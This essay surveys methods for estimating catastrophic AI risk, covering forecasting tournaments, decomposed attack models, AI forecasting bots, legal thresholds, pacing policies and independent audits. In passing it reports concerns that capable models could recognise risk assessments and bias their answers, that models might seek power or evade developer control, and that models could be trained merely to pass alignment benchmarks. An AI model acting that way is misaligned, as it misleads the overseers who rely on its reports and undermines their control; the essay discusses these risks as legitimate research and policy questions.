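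A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty about AI risk also weakens the essay's own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They could answer that it is easier to judge whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk than to estimate its size, but they would still need evidence that restrictions would raise it.

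Another reader's more damaging objection to the formula is that a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 doesn't show how much a policy would reduce the risk (r), which a government needs to know when choosing one. With asteroids, analysts can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then the effect of deflecting one. AI has no clear equivalent of "nobody acts", because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them, so two forecasters may both answer 5% while assuming very different amounts of safety work.

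*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also drew a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, titled *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The reply argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress, and that probabilities complement scenario planning. Tracking forecasters' accuracy works well for milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor already agree, but it is less useful for catastrophes, because accuracy about benchmarks doesn't reliably carry over to events in the wider world.

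Estimates can also help when nobody trusts the overall probability because, as Murray and colleagues argue, quantifying a risk makes it easier to see where people disagree. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI that plans, understands its situation and seeks power. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, 80% that companies would then have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would then seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%. A critic who thinks 14% is absurd has to say which of the four figures is too high, and that is more productive than arguing about the total.

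After the tournament, its organisers applied the same idea by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225% to 1%. The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six, so most of the groups' disagreement was not about when such AI would arrive.

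Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages are misleading when a risk is broken into steps and each step is very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 60% or 1%. The catastrophe's average probability is 2.8%. But in seven cases out of eight, the true probability is 0.36% or less, and the average is high only because of the one case in which all three steps are at 60%. Two experts who agree on every step could therefore report 2.8% and "well under 1%", depending on whether they give the average or the typical case. The average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, but someone who reads it as the most likely level of risk will be too pessimistic.

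### Weak points of the quantified models

Models like SaferAI's estimate each step of an attack separately, which makes them easier to criticize than a single guess. Jackson and colleagues used their workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining problems with these models. The list is candid, even though several of the paper's contributors built the models it compares and so have an interest in the method's success.

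Most models treat the steps as independent. Adding the missing dependencies means estimating more numbers, and if nobody knows their values, the new model may be more uncertain than the original. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use models with few parameters.

Models also leave out most of the ways things could go wrong. SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack out of hundreds of possible combinations, and nobody has an objective test for when a list is long enough. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. That makes them a poor basis for declaring a system safe, although they can still show which of the listed attacks matters most. If the estimates for the listed attacks are too high, however, they could exceed the true total risk and so not be lower bounds.

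When specialists have little data and must guess, a small change in an assumption can produce a very different total. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models would help. Extra detail may only hide how little anyone knows, because a model with 50 inputs looks more scientific than one with five, even if most of the 50 are guesses.

The most basic difficulty is that nobody can check the models against actual catastrophes, since the models are meant to help prevent them. Murray and colleagues point to biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But that limit is loose. Thirty years without an attack are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly probability of almost 10%, and the record from before capable AI existed is weak evidence about the risk afterwards.

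### How far the proposed remedies go

The easiest remedy is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes one input at a time across its plausible range and sees how the result changes. If an attack's success rate is known to within 10% but the number of attackers could be off by a factor of ten, more research on the success rate would be a waste of money. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Both checks test whether a model is coherent, but they can't reveal an attack that the modeller never thought of.

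Experiments can test single steps in a risk model. A model that used the forecasts for the laboratory trial with 153 novices would have overestimated the chance of success in the laboratory by a factor of about five. The trial couldn't test whether anyone would attempt a biological attack, but correcting one step by that much is real progress for a model built mostly on opinion.

Researchers can also partly check expert forecasts against records of ordinary crime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The institute's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total will soon show whether they are roughly right about everyday fraud, but it won't test their forecasts of an attack that shuts down a power grid.

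A bigger change would be to stop looking for one correct model. Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field should run several and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models with a weighted average,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is one model's probability and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A model that has predicted the weather well gets a larger weight. Weather forecasters can update the weights every day, but risk modellers have no catastrophes to learn from, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement. Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models could have made different mistakes. If two teams use the same benchmarks and consult the same few specialists, they can easily arrive at the same wrong answer.

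Models may also produce the same ranking of options when their totals are far apart, and Jackson and colleagues think this could matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Suppose one model estimates a hospital network's yearly losses from ransomware at $20 million and another at $500 million, but both estimate that backups would prevent 40% of the damage, email filters 25% and staff training 10%. The hospitals can put backups first without knowing which model is right, but they can't tell whether backups are worth buying. If backups cost $30 million a year, they would save $8 million a year according to the first model and $200 million according to the second.

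The tournament's superforecasters also ranked AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order as the philosopher Toby Ord, although their figures for AI differ 26-fold. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.0043% from natural causes. Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe, a broader category, are 10%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Specialists and superforecasters agreed on how to allocate an extra $10,000, and both gave the largest share to AI. But the ranking depends on the outcome, since superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

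Experts can express their uncertainty without giving a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends that governments also use other tools for describing uncertainty. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% tells a policymaker more by saying so than by answering 1%.

### AI systems as forecasters and simulated experts

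Few people know both AI and, say, virology well enough to estimate these risks, and their time is expensive. AI systems could fill the gap, and they have become good at ordinary forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time.

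Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 together trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a large panel of simulated experts isn't necessarily more accurate than a small, carefully chosen one.

A second comparison gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. However, the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

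Both records cover short-term questions. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions about events between January and May. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to bots as much as to people, since success on such questions doesn't show that a forecaster can predict a catastrophe decades away. Unlike people, AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers could test whether they exaggerate small risks. The same test would take a human forecaster many years. Researchers could also ask for the same probability as odds and as a percentage to see whether the answer changes.

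Risk modellers want AI to act as an expert and supply the numbers for each step of an attack, which is harder than forecasting next month's news. Jackson and colleagues describe promising early results, including a method called AutoElicit, in which a language model proposes starting estimates for a statistical model and human experts add what they know in plain language. Its developers tested it on structured problems where a right answer exists, such as medical classification. Another study found that language models could give informative estimates but favoured well-documented subjects and disagreed with one another.

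In cybersecurity, experts simulated by AI have given coherent estimates that point in a plausible direction, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate. SaferAI's human specialists sometimes expected a far larger increase in risk than its simulated experts did. This doesn't prove the simulated estimates wrong, because the human estimates were also guesses.

Asking AI to rate the danger of AI is also circular. If a model underestimates how useful systems like itself are to an attacker, its risk estimate will be too low, and that estimate may help decide whether a similar model is safe to release. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could recognise such assessments and bias their answers. Using a model from another developer would make deliberate bias less likely, but that model may have learned from the same published estimates. A simulated expert that gives a 3%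 chance of extinction may only be repeating the tournament's median, and a modeller who treats it as a second opinion would be counting the same 30 or so specialists twice.

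## Which decisions each kind of estimate can support

How good an estimate has to be depends on the decision. An expert's estimate that a risk is between 0.1% and 10% is too wide to settle whether a regulator should allow a new model, but it may be enough to justify a hospital keeping paper copies of its drug charts. A developer about to release a model needs an upper limit on the risk, and a legislator setting a threshold needs both a level of harm and its probability. Someone choosing between safeguards often needs only a ranking, while a health service planning for 2030 needs a set of scenarios.

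### Releasing a model

A developer doesn't have to know whether a model adds 1 in a million or 1 in a billion to the yearly risk of a catastrophe if it would release the model in either case. It only has to know that the risk is below the level it would refuse to accept. Capability tests are well suited to this as long as the model fails them. Once it passes, the limit has to come from the safeguards, which developers can also test. If n attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about

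p = 3/n

so 3,000 failed attempts put the rate below roughly 1 in 1,000. This holds only for attacks like the ones in the test, and a criminal with a new trick isn't a random draw from them.

Risk models are less suitable for setting an upper limit on risk because they leave out paths to harm that nobody listed. Futures scenarios do not help a company decide whether to release a particular model next week.

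Touzet and colleagues compared five other industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that each combines fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. AI developers can't offer such guarantees because they can't derive a model's behaviour from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, a developer's upper limit is a judgement based on tests.

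A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk from it is still low, because the warning should come before the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The low risk supports continuing to use the models, and the possible crossing supports preparing stronger safeguards for their successors.

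### Setting a legal threshold

A law that requires a company to act when a model becomes too dangerous has to define how much harm counts and how likely that harm must be. The main laws on advanced AI define the harm fairly specifically but include almost nothing about its likelihood.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could affect society on a large scale. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which treats risk modelling (tracing paths to harm) and risk estimation as separate tasks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts don't agree on what they are.

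The Code allows companies to express risk estimates in words or numbers. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies sort models into tiers based on capabilities, and adding risk estimates is optional. A company could therefore write detailed risk scenarios and still base its decision mainly on test scores.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish their thresholds and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but they can largely choose how to assess the risks. One company could read "material" as a 1% chance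 and another as 1 in 100,000.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law in one respect. It banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The signed act also leaves the choice of method to the developer.

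Legislators could fill the gap by adding a figure, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, but they would struggle to enforce it. A court can check whether a model scored above 80% on a test, but if one honest expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, it has no good way to decide between them. The approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend for companies therefore suits legislators too. They can use probabilities to decide where to set the threshold, but make the duties depend on something measurable.

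A ban does not require a probability estimate. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to the treaties that prohibit chemical and biological weapons outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly proposes legislation to prevent one danger, "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

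Amodei also wants governments to be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026) supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A law can't remove those disputes, but it can specify who makes the decision, what evidence they must see and how a company can appeal.

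### Choosing between safeguards

Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Lifland reported that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

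The two descriptions are compatible because Amodei was comparing six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive.

Six weeks shrink to a few days mainly because the project assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and use existing models to help them, so when the big training run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of improvements. What the company loses is the extra help that the new model would have given. In a simplified version of this reasoning, much cruder than the project's model, suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g. Getting it 42 days late then costs

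delay = 42 × g / (1 + g) days

If the new model would make research 6% faster, the delay is about 2.4 days, but at 50% faster, it is 14 days. The delay therefore depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers already have.

This calculation also depends on whether research continues at the same pace. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that slows the remaining capabilities work, the true delay is longer than calculated. Lifland also thinks the project's estimate is slightly too low.

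The project and its staff have published estimates for other ways of slowing AI down, which make a comparison possible. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is testing 14 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes another, a 15% cap that would shift computing power from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety work.

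| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting period of 14 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
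| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Computing cap of 15% from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion" (runaway improvement of AI by AI) | About 1 year |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new AI model, including later ones that would speed up research much more. Gould and Bostock ran the project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Their result is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can't reveal a mistake in the project's model.

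There are good reasons to doubt the model's absolute figures. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected in February that the model had 33 parameters and was extremely sensitive to time horizons. The project itself accepted that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added an alternative based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

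Progress soon outpaced the revised model's forecasts as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

The ranking of policies is more reliable than the estimated delays. Even if the estimates are off by a factor of three, a long waiting period for every AI model still delays AI more than a single six-week pause.

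But a ranking by delay doesn't measure safety, because the estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks and how competitors respond. If better security stops someone from stealing the weights, that could matter far more than two days. Competitors might use the time to catch up or, as Amodei hopes, copy the practice.

A policy can reduce risk without delaying AI capabilities, as an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates. In the model, an AI company can take computing power for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any capability, but doing so early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In both cases, the policy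 comes within one percentage point of the best tested policy that also cuts capabilities research, so a regulator could see that it compares well without knowing whether the starting risk was 75% or 25%.

### Preparing public services

A public service often has to commit money years before anyone knows how AI will develop. Suppose an ambulance service is choosing a backup for its dispatch system in case a cyberattack disables it. A basic backup costs £3 million and a full one £10 million. The table adds invented losses from attacks to those costs.

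| Plan | Total cost if attacks are rare | Total cost if attacks are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | £0 | £30m |
| Basic backup | £3m | £11m |
| Full backup | £10m | £12m |

The basic backup is never more than £3 million worse than the best choice, while having no backup could turn out £19 million worse. A manager who knows only that attacks could be frequent or infrequent therefore has a good reason to buy the basic backup. The basic backup also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of frequent attacks is above about 14%, so experts who put that chance at 20% and 90% would recommend the same purchase. The probability affects the choice only if someone thinks it could be below about 14%.

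Futures scenarios fit this kind of decision better than a single forecast date, which can change quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By 10 November, the whole forecasting team thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A health service can't rewrite its staffing plans every three months, but it can prepare several and decide in advance which developments would make it switch, such as a sharp rise in attacks on hospitals.

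Emergency planners also have to divide a limited budget between AI and other dangers, which they can't do from a set of scenarios alone. The UK's National Risk Register places dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact, an approach Touzet and colleagues call semi-quantitative. Rough categories are good enough for deciding whether to stockpile vaccines or spare servers first, and planners don't have to defend a figure such as 0.3%.

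### Who makes the estimates and who checks them

Developers know the most about their AI systems but also have the most to lose from a high estimate. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits society has already set. This works only if the auditors can see the evidence and aren't beholden to the company.

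METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to get both. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions, but the reviewers had seen little beyond the company's own account.

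METR saw extensive internal data for its November assessments and was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on how far AI was speeding up research. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether that reason was about safety, commercial interests or both. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings.

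Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits the company to giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. This would give the public more reason to trust the results, provided the government also decided what the testers could publish.

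Ajeya Cotra doubts that audits can do much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that an auditor needs a standard to check against, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

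Anthropic replies to such demands that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The first concern is convincing for details of biological weapons tests, but much less so for the methods behind a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, under which a company could publish its methods and main assumptions but show the dangerous details only to regulators and vetted experts.

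A company's use of computing power is easier to audit than a probability. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Rules such as Anthropic's 14-day wait would depend on this kind of check, because a company could otherwise break them on unmonitored computers. The reports would also give outside forecasters better data on how soon the next model is likely to arrive, though they wouldn't show how dangerous a model is.
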